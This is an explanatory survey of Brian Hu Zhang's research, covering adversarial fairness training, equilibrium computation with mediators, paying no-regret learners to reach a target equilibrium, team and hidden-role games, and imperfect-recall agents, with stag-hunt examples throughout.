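# Brian Hu Zhang on game theory, equilibrium computation and cooperative AI

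## Brian Hu Zhang's career, the 2018 fairness paper and the concepts the later work uses

Brian Hu Zhang is a computer scientist who works on computational game theory, the study of algorithms for situations where several parties make decisions and each party's result depends on what the others do. Most of Zhang's papers are about games with many moves and some hidden information, such as poker. Zhang studies what equilibria, or stable patterns of play, these games have, whether a computer can find them in reasonable time, and whether players who learn from experience will reach them. Card games and chess variants serve as test cases, but the same mathematics applies to auctions and negotiations.

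### Career

Zhang took bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, with an honors thesis under Gregory Valiant, and then a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) under Tuomas Sandholm, co-creator of the first superhuman poker programs. The early entries on Zhang's own publication list cover quantum computing in 2016, then in 2018 one paper on making machine-learning systems robust to hostile inputs and another on fairness. Nearly all the entries from 2020 onward are about games. As of May 2026 the list had 35 entries, all of them joint work. Sandholm is a co-author on 31, the CMU game theorist Vincent Conitzer on eight, and Caspar Oesterheld, who also works on game theory, on two.

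Zhang's thesis proposal, *New Solution Concepts, Algorithms, and Applications for Extensive-Form Games* (August 2024), divided the doctoral work into four parts. The first covers games between two teams, including games such as Mafia in which some players' allegiance is secret. The second covers mediators, outside parties who send messages or payments to the players, and the third covers learning over repeated play. The fourth covers programs that keep computing during a game, and it produced a strong program for dark chess, a variant in which each side sees only part of the board. Sandholm chaired the committee, and the other members were Conitzer, J. Zico Kolter, Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia and the economist Roger Myerson of the University of Chicago. The part on mediators builds on Myerson's theory of communication in games.

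At the start of that proposal, Zhang writes that any agent acting among others with their own incentives needs a game-theoretically sound design, "lest the agents perform suboptimally or even unsafely". This sentence is Zhang's fullest public remark on AI safety.

ACM SIGAI and AAAI, two professional societies for AI researchers, gave Zhang's dissertation an honorable mention in their joint 2025 award. CMU's computer science school also gave it an honorable mention, and the university nominated it for the ACM Dissertation Award. Zhang was the first holder of CMU's Hans J. Berliner fellowship in AI, which goes to one student a year. As of May 2026, Zhang was a postdoc at MIT with Constantinos Daskalakis and Gabriele Farina and was looking for an academic post.

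### The 2018 fairness paper

Zhang was most likely the main contributor to *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), since the paper lists Zhang first and the order is not alphabetical. Zhang's own publication list also puts Zhang first, as does the bibliography dblp for both the preprint and the conference version. Google's publication page gives the order as Lemoine, Zhang and Mitchell, but it also carries a different abstract and may preserve an earlier draft, so the published order should take precedence. Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell were at Google. The paper gives Zhang's affiliation as Stanford, and neither it nor Zhang's homepage mentions a Google post or internship.

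A model trained on biased data reproduces the bias. To address this, Zhang and colleagues train two models against each other. A predictor takes inputs X and outputs Ŷ, a guess at the true answer Y, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An adversary takes the predictor's output and learns to recover a protected attribute Z, such as sex. If even a very good adversary predicts Z no better with the output than without it, the output carries no information about Z.

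The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness results. If the adversary receives only Ŷ, defeating it produces demographic parity, meaning that predictions are statistically independent of sex. If it also receives the true answer Y, defeating it produces equality of odds. Men and women who actually earn over $50,000 are then equally likely to get a positive prediction, and the same holds among men and women who earn less. The two standards generally conflict, so a user of the method has to choose between them.

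Both models learn by gradient descent, that is, by small changes to their weights that reduce a loss, a number measuring their errors. The adversary takes ordinary steps to reduce its loss L_A. The predictor, with weights W and loss L_P, moves its weights in the direction opposite to

$$\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \alpha\,\nabla_W L_A .$$

The first term is the normal learning update. The projection term removes the part of that update that lies along the adversary's gradient, and the last term raises the adversary's loss, with a strength α that the user sets.

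An example with two weights shows why the projection matters. Suppose the predictor's gradient is (3, 1) and the adversary's is (1, 0). Normal learning moves the weights along (−3, −1), which lowers both the predictor's loss and the adversary's, so the predictions reveal more about sex. Adding only the last term, with α = 0.1, changes the direction to (−2.9, −1), which still lowers the adversary's loss. Adding the projection as well changes it to (0.1, −1), which raises the adversary's loss while still lowering the predictor's, though far more slowly.

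Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models converge, and if the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's, the adversary gains nothing from the prediction. If the adversary is sufficiently powerful, this is enough to make the predictor fair. Such an adversary's lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Ŷ is known, which is smaller than the original uncertainty whenever Ŷ and Z are related. The researchers concede that most neural networks do not meet the assumptions.

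An experiment on synthetic data shows why deleting the protected attribute is not enough. The protected attribute is a coin flip, r, that shifts a hidden quantity. The model receives r and a noisy measurement of that quantity, u, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement is positive. Ordinary logistic regression gives u and r about equal weight, 0.7 each. Dropping r would leave u, which tends to be higher when r is 1. The adversarial method finds weights of about 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r, and the difference u − r does not depend on r.

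The main test used the UCI Adult dataset, which is drawn from census records. The task was to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the goal was equality of odds between the sexes. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates changed as follows.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners wrongly predicted to earn over $50,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
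| High earners the model missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The method nearly closes the gaps, as intended, with a modest loss of accuracy. In the bottom row, however, the gap between high-earning men and women narrowed almost entirely because the model did worse on men, which equality of odds allows. The model had missed 1,194 of the 3,256 high-earning men and now missed 1,416, while its misses among the 590 high-earning women fell only from 265 to 263. Zhang and colleagues report that the remaining differences are not statistically significant, but with only 590 women in the group, a gap of three percentage points would not have been significant either.

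Training was also difficult. At first the models tended to end up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds, and the authors had to increase α over time while shrinking the predictor's steps. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and leave its stability as an open question. Zhang's publication list has no later paper on fairness.

### The stag hunt and the basic concepts

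The adversary is trained to lower its loss and the predictor is trained to raise it, so their training is a kind of game. The later papers are about games in general, and the stag hunt, a very small game, is enough to introduce most of the concepts they use.

Ann and Bob go hunting. Each decides whether to hunt a stag or a hare without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

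| | Bob: stag | Bob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Both hunting stag is one, since a hunter who switches gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is another, since a hunter who switches gets nothing. So the game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and once the pair is in the bad one neither can get out without the other. (There is also an equilibrium in which each goes for the stag with probability 3/4. It pays 3 on average, no better than the hare.)

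The same game can be written as a tree, which is called an extensive-form game. Ann picks stag or hare at the root, each choice leads to a position where Bob picks, and the four end points give the payoffs. Bob cannot tell his two positions apart, so they form one information set, and his strategy must be the same at both. If Bob could see Ann's choice, the positions would be separate information sets, and Ann could safely pick stag because Bob would then do best by picking stag too.

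Perfect recall means a player never forgets what it once knew or did. Suppose Ann packs either a spear or a snare at dawn and at noon comes to a fork, with stags one way and hares the other. If she has forgotten what she packed, both noon positions fall into one information set, and she has imperfect recall. If she tosses one coin at dawn to choose between two plans, spear with the stag path or snare with the hare path, her weapon always matches her path, but if she tosses separate coins at dawn and noon, they match only half the time. Kuhn's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that for a player with perfect recall these two ways of randomising can always produce the same results. Without perfect recall the equivalence fails. Zhang's work on teams has to deal with this because a team whose members see different things is in much the same position as one forgetful player.

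Players can also coordinate through a signal. A correlated equilibrium is a way of drawing recommendations for all players such that each does best by following its own. For example, a trusted friend could toss a coin and tell both hunters "stag" on heads and "hare" on tails. Each hunter knows the other has heard the same word, so each does best to follow it, and each averages 3.5. The hunters would do better still if the friend always recommended the stag, so some correlated equilibria, like some Nash equilibria, are better than others.

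One way the hunters could reach an equilibrium is by learning. Regret is how much more a player would have earned over past rounds with the best fixed strategy, and a no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round tends to zero. Regret matching plus, which Zhang uses in many experiments, is a simple method with this property. The learner keeps a tally for each action. After each round, it adds to each tally what that action would have earned minus what the learner's own mix of actions earned. It then resets negative tallies to zero, and in the next round it plays each action in proportion to its tally.

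If Ann and Bob both learn this way and start by tossing a coin, then in the first round hunting stag is worth 2 on average, hunting hare 3, and the coin toss 2.5. The hare's tally rises to 0.5, while the stag's falls to −0.5 and is reset to zero. Both hunt hare in every later round, because hunting stag is worth nothing against a partner who hunts hare. Each hunter's total regret stays at 0.5 however long they play, so their average regret per round tends to zero. By the usual standard of learning theory both have done well, but each earns 3 a round when they could each earn 4 by hunting stag together.

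If each player had started by choosing the stag with probability 0.8, hunting the stag would have been worth 3.2 to the other, more than the hare, and the same rule would have led both to the stag, so the starting point alone makes the difference. This fits the general theorem, also stated in MIT lecture slides, that when all players are no-regret learners, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. "Coarse" means that each player must decide whether to obey before hearing its recommendation, a weaker requirement than in a correlated equilibrium. Both hunting outcomes meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach. Zhang and co-authors later showed how an outside party can lead such learners to the better outcome with small payments.

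Nash equilibria have stronger guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. All the equilibria of such a game give a player the same payoff, and a player who follows one gets at least that much on average, whatever the opponent does. In a game that favours neither side, this means not losing in expectation, as the poker researcher Noam Brown puts it. The equilibria are also exchangeable, meaning that if each player computes one separately, the two strategies still form an equilibrium together. This can fail in the stag hunt, where Ann catches nothing if she follows the stag equilibrium and Bob follows the hare equilibrium. No-regret learning also has a stronger guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, since the average strategies of two such learners approach a Nash equilibrium.

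This helps explain a strategy used in much of the later work. In a profile for Gkatzelis and Hartline (2024), *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2025*, Zhang describes a framework that turns other problems, from designing auctions to finding the best correlated equilibrium, into zero-sum games, for which fast methods already exist.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a fixed power of the size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, so they treat NP-hardness as strong evidence that no algorithm solves every case quickly.

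Finding a Nash equilibrium does not fit this scheme well, because every finite game has one, so the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. The hard part is finding one, which is among the hardest problems in a class of search problems called PPAD. Daskalakis, later Zhang's host at MIT, helped prove this. Researchers know of no fast general algorithm for such problems and doubt that one exists.

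An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall can be found in polynomial time, even when the game is a large tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard. In games that are not zero-sum, finding any Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Correlated equilibria are easier to find, at least in a two-player game written as a table like the one above. The best one is the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the stag hunt, both players hunt the stag every time under the best correlated equilibrium. But converting a game tree into a table requires a row or column for every complete plan a player could make, and a player with 100 information sets and two choices at each has about 10^30 plans.

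## Computing the best equilibrium and paying learners to play it

In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022), Zhang and Sandholm avoided turning the game tree into a huge table by adding a mediator to the tree as an extra player. They then searched for the mediator's best strategy.

### A mediator in the game tree

In the new game, a player who is about to move first reports what it knows to the mediator. The mediator replies with a recommended action, and the player then acts. The player may lie, stay silent or ignore the advice. Its direct strategy is to report truthfully and do as the mediator recommends. By the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, any equilibrium outcome of a more elaborate exchange of messages can also arise when everyone is direct. So Zhang and Sandholm fix the players' strategies at the direct ones, which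 leaves the mediator's strategy μ as the only unknown:

$$\max_{\mu}\; c^{\top}\mu \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{x_i}\; \mu^{\top}A_i x_i \le 0 \ \text{ for every player } i .$$

The first expression is the objective, such as the players' total payoff, when everyone is direct. The second is the most that player i could gain by switching to another strategy x_i while the others stay direct. Both are linear in μ, and a routine conversion turns the problem into a linear program. The program stays small because an equilibrium only has to rule out gains from one player deviating, so the augmented tree can omit cases where two players deviate. Its size grows at worst roughly as the square of the original tree's size.

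Different rules for the mediator give different kinds of equilibrium. Suppose Ann can see from a hill whether stags are nearby, and Bob cannot. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator may use Ann's report when it advises Bob, but Ann may lie, so the scheme must give her no reason to. A certification equilibrium limits the false reports a player can make. In its strictest form, full certification, Ann can withhold what she saw but cannot lie about it. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a joint plan in advance and reveals each recommendation only when a player reaches the information set it concerns, so its advice to Bob cannot depend on what Ann saw.

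This last restriction makes the problem hard. A mediator that must advise Bob as though it had never heard from Ann is a player with imperfect recall. If the mediator had perfect recall, any of its random strategies could be written as one number for each sequence of its own moves, subject to simple linear constraints. With imperfect recall, strategies generally have no such short description. Zhang and Sandholm show that optimal communication equilibria can be computed in polynomial time, as can optimal certification equilibria under a mild condition on which messages players can send. Finding an optimal extensive-form correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, although it is easy in two-player games without chance moves. For the hard cases, they use the team belief DAG, a compact graph that Zhang and others developed for teams.

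In practice the ranking often reverses. In a smuggling game with 5,632 end points, where a smuggler can bribe a sheriff, the best communication equilibrium took 17 minutes to compute, while the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium took 2.5 seconds. Full certification was fast throughout. In one ridesharing game it took 0.19 seconds, while the other two each took more than six minutes.

The best total payoff also depends on the type of equilibrium. In the smuggling game, it was 15 under full certification and 0.82 under communication, so letting the players lie eliminated nearly all of it. Payments can restore much of the loss. In a smaller version of the game, letting the mediator pay the players raised the best result under communication from 0.82 to 42, even after subtracting the payments.

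### The search as a zero-sum game

Linear programs become slow on large trees, whereas learning methods for two-player zero-sum games have scaled to full-size poker. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, therefore recast the problem as a contest between the mediator, who proposes a scheme, and a deviator, who looks for a player with a reason to disobey it:

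$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\;x}\;\; c^{\top}\mu-\lambda\sum_{i}\mu^{\top}A_i x_i .$$

The multiplier λ is the mediator's penalty for each unit that a player could gain by deviating. When λ exceeds a critical value that depends on the game, the mediator's optimal strategies are exactly the optimal equilibria.

Below that value, the mediator may prefer a scheme that is not an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose the mediator scores 1 whenever Ann hunts stag while Bob hunts hare, and it always recommends this. Ann could gain 3 by switching to hare and Bob could gain 1 by switching to stag, so the scheme is worth 1 − 4λ. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.6, which is more than the 3/13 the mediator would get from the best correlated equilibrium. At λ = 1 it is −3, so the mediator drops the scheme.

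For a fixed λ, the contest is a game tree. Chance decides whether anyone may deviate and, if so, which player. The deviator then plays on that player's behalf while everyone else is direct. But payoffs in this game scale with λ, and the critical value can be large. A solver then needs very high precision, which deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error) usually can't reach.

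The second version keeps payoffs between −2 and 2. It sets a target τ for the objective and lets the deviator object either that the scheme scores below τ or that some player gains by deviating. If an equilibrium worth at least τ exists, the value of this game is zero; otherwise it is negative. The solver can therefore find the best achievable τ by binary search. Finding it to within 1% of the possible range means solving seven games instead of one, but none of them to extreme precision.

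Zhang and colleagues tested the first version against linear programming on 23 games, with a target accuracy of 1% of each game's payoff range. On one instance of Leduc poker, a simplified poker with a small deck, linear programming took 8 minutes 43 seconds to find an optimal coarse correlated equilibrium for the tree, and learning took 5.13 seconds. On a bridge endgame with 910,737 nodes, linear programming failed to find the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium within an hour, while learning found it in 13 seconds. Linear programming was faster in some cases, such as one game of Battleship, where it found the certification equilibrium in 37.00 seconds and learning took 40.45. The reported times also somewhat overstate learning's advantage, because they are the best over several settings of the algorithm. Someone with a new game would have to find good settings first, which might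 cancel out a twofold speedup but is unlikely to cancel out a hundredfold one.

The same method can design auctions. The researchers took two bidders with a budget of 1 each and sold one item in each of two rounds. Each bidder's value for an item was 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, at random. The computed auction makes honest bidding optimal, up to a small numerical error, and raises more revenue than every second-price auction they compared it with. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The computed auction gives an item away free 8% of the time, which the researchers explain can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier and so make the bidding more competitive. For a four-round auction too big for exact methods, they combined the bounded version with deep reinforcement learning and obtained revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction exceeded 1. The version with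 the multiplier did not work with deep learning.

### Paying learners to reach the target

Computing a good equilibrium doesn't make anyone play it, as the two learning hunters showed. The same ten researchers took up this problem in a companion paper, *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023). They consider a mediator who watches a game over T rounds and may add non-negative payments to the players' payoffs. The mediator knows the game and a bound R(T) on each player's regret, but not how the players learn.

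Steering aims to make both the average payment per round and the directness gap tend to zero. The directness gap is the difference between how often play reaches each end point of the game and how often it would under the target, summed over all end points. Players may still plan to depart from the target in situations that never arise.

Take a game written as a table, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a target in which each player i has one prescribed action, d_i. The mediator would like d_i to be player i's best choice whatever the others do. If the others are direct, it already is at least as good as anything else, since the target is an equilibrium. If someone else is not, being direct may be costly, but never by more than 1. So the mediator pays a direct player 1 in compensation whenever another player strays. This step comes from earlier work by Dov Monderer and Moshe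 Tennenholtz. It can leave a player indifferent, so the mediator adds a small bonus α for being direct. The two payments combine into

$$p_i=(d_i\cdot x_i)\Big(\alpha+1-\prod_{j\ne i}d_j\cdot x_j\Big),$$

where d_i · x_i is the probability that player i takes its prescribed action.

In the stag hunt, dividing the payoffs by 4 makes a shared stag worth 1 and a hare 0.75. With the stag as the target, Ann's position becomes:

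| | Bob: stag | Bob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own payoff from stag | 1 | 0 |
| Payment to Ann for stag | α | 1 + α |
| **Ann's total from stag** | **1 + α** | **1 + α** |
| **Ann's total from hare** | **0.75** | **0.75** |

Hunting the stag is now better for Ann whatever Bob does. If two hunters start with a coin toss and learn by regret matching plus, they would hunt hares forever without payments, but the payments lead both to hunt the stag from the second round on. After that, the mediator no longer pays compensation, only the bonus.

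A larger bonus α makes players stop deviating sooner but costs more in every round. A player gives up at least α each time it deviates, so a player with little regret cannot have deviated often. With n players and ε = 4nR(T)/T, the players' average rates of deviation add up to at most ε/α. (The factor of 4 allows for the payments widening the range of payoffs and so increasing the regret.) The directness gap is then at most 2ε/α, and the average payment to each player is at most α + ε/α. Setting α = √ε balances the two and makes both bounds 2√ε.

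For two hunters with R(T) = √T, ε is 8/√T. The bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds and about 0.018 after ten billion. It shrinks as T^(−1/4), so a tenfold improvement takes ten thousand times as many rounds. Over the same span, the bound on total payments rises from about 180,000 to 180 million. These guarantees hold even for the least cooperative learners the regret bound allows, and the hunters above did far better.

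### What steering cannot do

The total payment has to keep growing as play continues. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget B is enough by describing learners for whom it fails. After an initial stretch, these learners play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payments. When it is not, they switch to play that earns them more than ½ in payments, which can happen fewer than 2B times before the budget runs out. Their regret stays within the allowed bound, yet they play the bad equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds.

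In game trees, the payments needed depend on what the mediator can see. If it sees each player's full strategy, including the moves the player would have made in positions that never came up, a similar payment rule works at the same T^(−1/4) rate, and no single payment exceeds 3. If it sees only the path of play, which is more realistic, no constant cap on payments per round works for every game.

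The counterexample is a stag hunt with n players. Usually one random player moves alone and gets ½ for choosing the hare and nothing for the stag. With probability 1/(n+1), all the players move in turn, starting from a random player, and each gets 1 if all choose the stag. Players can't tell which case they are in. The best equilibrium is for everyone to hunt stags, but suppose everyone starts out hunting hares. The mediator could pay players for choosing the stag when alone, but it would then have to keep paying in the target equilibrium, where they always do this. The only other useful payment is to a player who goes first in the group and chooses the stag, when the next player chooses the hare. A player goes first in the group only 1/n as often as the player moves alone, so the payment has to be about n/2 to offset the ½ lost by choosing the stag alone. With enough players, this exceeds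 any fixed cap.

If the cap may grow with T, steering is possible again. The mediator pays every player α when all have been direct, and otherwise pays a large sum P to each player who has been direct. With regret of order √T, P grows like T^(1/8), average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), and the directness gap shrinks like T^(−1/4). The paper's introduction describes this as a full-feedback result, but Theorem 5.7 covers the case where the mediator sees only the path. The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of rounds. For a game with nine end points and R(T) = √T, the bound on average payments after ten billion rounds is still about 1.35, which is more than the range of the game's payoffs.

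To steer players to an equilibrium in which they randomise, the mediator needs to give advice as well as money. Suppose two players each gain 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they don't, and the mediator wants the equilibrium in which both toss coins. Players who choose a non-random equilibrium of the game with payments whenever one exists have no regret, but they never settle into tossing coins unless the mediator keeps paying. If the mediator can recommend actions, "follow the recommendation" is a single fixed strategy in the mediator-augmented game, so the earlier payment rules apply to it. This extends steering to communication and extensive-form correlated equilibria, among others.

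The mediator can look for the best equilibrium while it steers. It runs a learning algorithm on the zero-sum contest with the deviator and pays the players to follow its current proposal. The payments, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink like T^(−1/6). Except in games written as tables, this method requires the mediator to see the players' full strategies. The researchers left open whether the same can be done without seeing them.

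Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds for games where the mediator sees only the path of play. The learners ran CFR+, a version of regret matching plus for game trees, on four benchmark games (three-player Kuhn poker, the smuggling game, Battleship and ridesharing). After ten rounds without payments, the mediator began steering them towards a precomputed equilibrium. In most cases a fixed cap of 8 or less brought the learners to the exact target in a finite number of rounds, and higher caps worked faster but cost more. The mediator adjusted the bonus in response to the directness gap instead of using the values from the theorem. The results are good evidence that modest payments can move one strong type of learner, but they do not test the worst cases that the theorem covers.

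### When the mediator does not know the game

All these methods need the players' payoffs to compute a target or the right compensation, but a real marketplace or regulator seldom knows them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to infer the payoffs from how players respond to payments. Zhang and Tao Lin contributed equally to the paper.

The researchers set up another zero-sum game. The player maximises its payoff plus the payment, and the mediator minimises the same quantity, using payments that must add up to m across the player's m actions. The mediator's only optimal strategy is to make all the actions equally attractive, and it gets there by repeatedly lowering the payment on whatever the player chooses and raising the others. Simply raising the payment for an action until the player starts choosing it can give misleading results, because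 a learner's behaviour also reflects past payments, and a learner that has built up negative regret may take a long time to react.

Suppose a lone hunter secretly values a hare 0.4 more than a stag. The payments for each start at 1, and their averages approach 0.8 for the hare and 1.2 for the stag. The difference between these averages equals the hunter's hidden preference of 0.4. Only such differences can be recovered, but they are all that a player's incentives depend on.

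With several players, the mediator learns the payoffs of one player at a time and pays the others to take specified actions. It sends each of them a signal naming an action and pays 2 for taking it, which is more than they could gain by doing anything else. The number of rounds needed for precision ε is a polynomial in M, the number of combinations of actions, divided by ε². The researchers prove that under any method, the number of rounds must grow at least roughly in proportion to M, which is already 1,024 for ten players with two actions each. Once the mediator has learned the payoffs, it computes the best equilibrium, counting payments as a cost, and steers the players towards it. Its average result, net of payments, comes within a term of order T^(−1/4) of the best that any mediator could guarantee against no-regret learners, even one that knew the game from the start. In this version,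 payments need not shrink to zero if they improve the outcome by enough to justify their cost.

The method's two main limits are that it covers only games written as tables and that it assumes players have no regret for each signal separately, which is a stronger assumption than having no regret overall.

Other researchers have since extended steering. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, study very large populations of interchangeable agents, where the mediator knows neither the rewards nor how actions change the agents' situation, but gets noisy samples of the rewards. The agents must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole run. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) combines payments with control over what players learn about an uncertain state of the world,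 and concludes that constant payments are necessary for steering to succeed in every game of that kind.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) addresses the case that the 2023 paper left open. The mediator sees only the path of play, does not know the players' payoffs, and steers them towards the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium while still learning what it is. Up to logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink as T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink as T^(−1/8).

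They make the obvious method work by giving players a new label, or context, for every test. The mediator offers a fixed payment for one action and counts how often the player takes it. If the player takes it at least three quarters of the time, the payment was roughly enough to make up for the action's disadvantage. If the player takes it at most a quarter of the time, the payment was too little or only just enough. Tests at two payment levels always narrow the range for the payment needed. The method requires players to start learning afresh under each label and to have no regret under each one, so it answers the open question only for such learners.

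The method also requires a very large number of tests, because Yorulmaz and Başar run them for every combination of complete plans the players could have. The mediator-augmented game was built to avoid handling so many plans. Zhang and colleagues had already asked whether a mediator could steer players without first learning all their payoffs, and a practical method for large game trees probably depends on the answer.

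## Teams, forgetful agents and symmetric games

A team that can plan before a game but cannot talk during it is like one player with imperfect recall. Suppose Ann sees a random bit and then says "0" or "1". Her teammate Bob and their opponent Carol hear her, and each guesses the bit. The team gets 1 if Bob is right and Carol is wrong, and −1 otherwise. A single coordinator making both Ann's and Bob's moves would know the bit when speaking as Ann but have forgotten it when guessing as Bob. Conversely, a forgetful player can be treated as a team with one member for each information set.

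If Ann and Bob randomise separately, Carol can learn as much from Ann's message as Bob can, and the team averages −1/2 at best. They do better by tossing a coin together before the game. If it lands heads, Ann tells the truth and Bob believes her. If it lands tails, she says the opposite and he reverses it. Bob is always right, while Carol, who never saw the coin, is wrong half the time, so the team averages 0.

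### The team belief DAG

A program looking for the best way to randomise jointly has to search over mixtures of complete team plans, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm introduced a more compact description in *Team Belief DAG* (2022). Carminati, Zhang and colleagues give the fullest account in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* has accepted. They replace the forgetful coordinator with one who sees only what the whole team will continue to know, and so has nothing to forget. In poker, this coordinator would hear the bets but see nobody's cards.

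The coordinator starts from a belief, a set of positions that the team as a whole cannot yet tell apart. Two positions are linked if both can lead to the same information set of some team member, now or later, and a belief is a set of positions connected by these links, directly or through other positions. "Bit is 0" and "bit is 1" form one belief because Bob may later be unable to tell them apart, even though Ann can.

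The coordinator then issues a prescription, which assigns an action to every information set in the belief. Ann's prescription must cover both values of the bit she might see, so there are four possible prescriptions: tell the truth, reverse it, always say 0, or always say 1. She takes the action prescribed for the bit she saw.

A public observation then narrows the belief. If the prescription was to tell the truth and Ann says "0", the bit must be 0. If the prescription was to always say "0", the bit could still be 0 or 1, and Bob has to guess.

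The last step is to merge duplicate positions. The position in which the bit is 0, Ann says "0" and Bob guesses 0 can arise when Ann is telling the truth or when she always says 0. A tree would contain this position once for each strategy, but one copy is enough because the rest of the game depends only on the current belief. Merging the copies produces a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way arrows without loops. The team needs no coordinator during play, because it can draw a complete plan at random beforehand and each member can follow a part of it.

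Regret minimisation works on this graph much as it does on a tree. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for large poker games, places a small learner at every decision point. In each round, a pass down the graph computes how likely the current strategy is to reach each point, and a pass back up computes what each choice would have earned. Where several arrows lead into one point, the downward pass adds their probabilities and the upward pass sends that point's value back along each arrow. Carminati and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the same strategies in every round as CFR on the full tree. When two teams play each other this way, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium between the teams, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds.

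The cost of a round is proportional to the number of arrows, E. For a game with |H| positions and at most b actions at each,

$$E \le |H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}.$$

Here k measures how unequally the team's information is spread. It is the largest number of latest information sets that the team's members might have passed through, taken over all situations the team can publicly recognise. In the example k is 3, for Ann's two possible bits and the word Bob heard. The corresponding bound for the tree also has the game's depth in its exponent. Some exponential growth is unavoidable, since finding a team's best plan is NP-hard even with no opponent.

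The experiments show the same dependence on k. The table gives times for two players teaming up against a third, with a target error of 0.001. Column generation, the earlier method, adds complete team plans one at a time.

| Game | Positions | k | Building the DAG | CFR on the DAG | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 5-bet limit | 1,299,005 | 4 | 18 s | 11 s | over 6 h |
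| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 1 min 3 s | 23 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 6 s | 4.7 s | 0.23 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | – | 0.84 s |

The DAG is far better when teammates know nearly the same things, but it fails on a small game in which each teammate holds one of many possible cards. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so k can be as high as 2,652. Even 3^2652 has more than 1,200 digits, so the method cannot solve that game directly.

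### Hidden roles

In party games such as Mafia and Avalon, a minority of players knows everyone's role but the majority does not, so players may not know who their teammates are. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the first general definition of equilibrium for such games in *Hidden-Role Games*. They split each player into two, one who acts if the player is on the majority's side and one who acts if not. This turns the game into an ordinary team game, except that nobody can see which of the two is acting.

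A hidden-role equilibrium is the majority's best joint strategy against a minority that knows this strategy and responds as well as it can. The majority commits first because, if the minority had to, the majority could agree on a password that the minority did not know and use it to identify one another immediately.

The main theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the game's value when the number of players is fixed, players can talk privately, and the minority is less than half of the players and controlled by a single adversary. The proof adds a mediator on the majority's side, much like the one used to compute optimal equilibria. Majority players report honestly and follow its advice. The adversary may lie, but only with reports that a majority player could have sent. This leaves a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the adversary. The proof then replaces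 the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets players compute jointly without revealing their inputs, provided that more than half are honest.

Carminati and colleagues used this approach to solve complete five- and six-player versions of Avalon exactly, although these have more than 10^56 information sets. The solutions assume players who can carry out cryptographic protocols, so they are of little use as a guide to how people should argue around a table. In most cases outside the theorem's conditions, computing the equilibrium is NP-hard or coNP-hard (coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check).

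### Why an AI agent might forget

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give several reasons why an AI agent may forget by design. To protect privacy, a driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store information about that person. A distributed agent may have to act in one place before it learns what happened in another. Developers may also test a copy of an agent in simulation, and the deployed agent does not know what the copy did.

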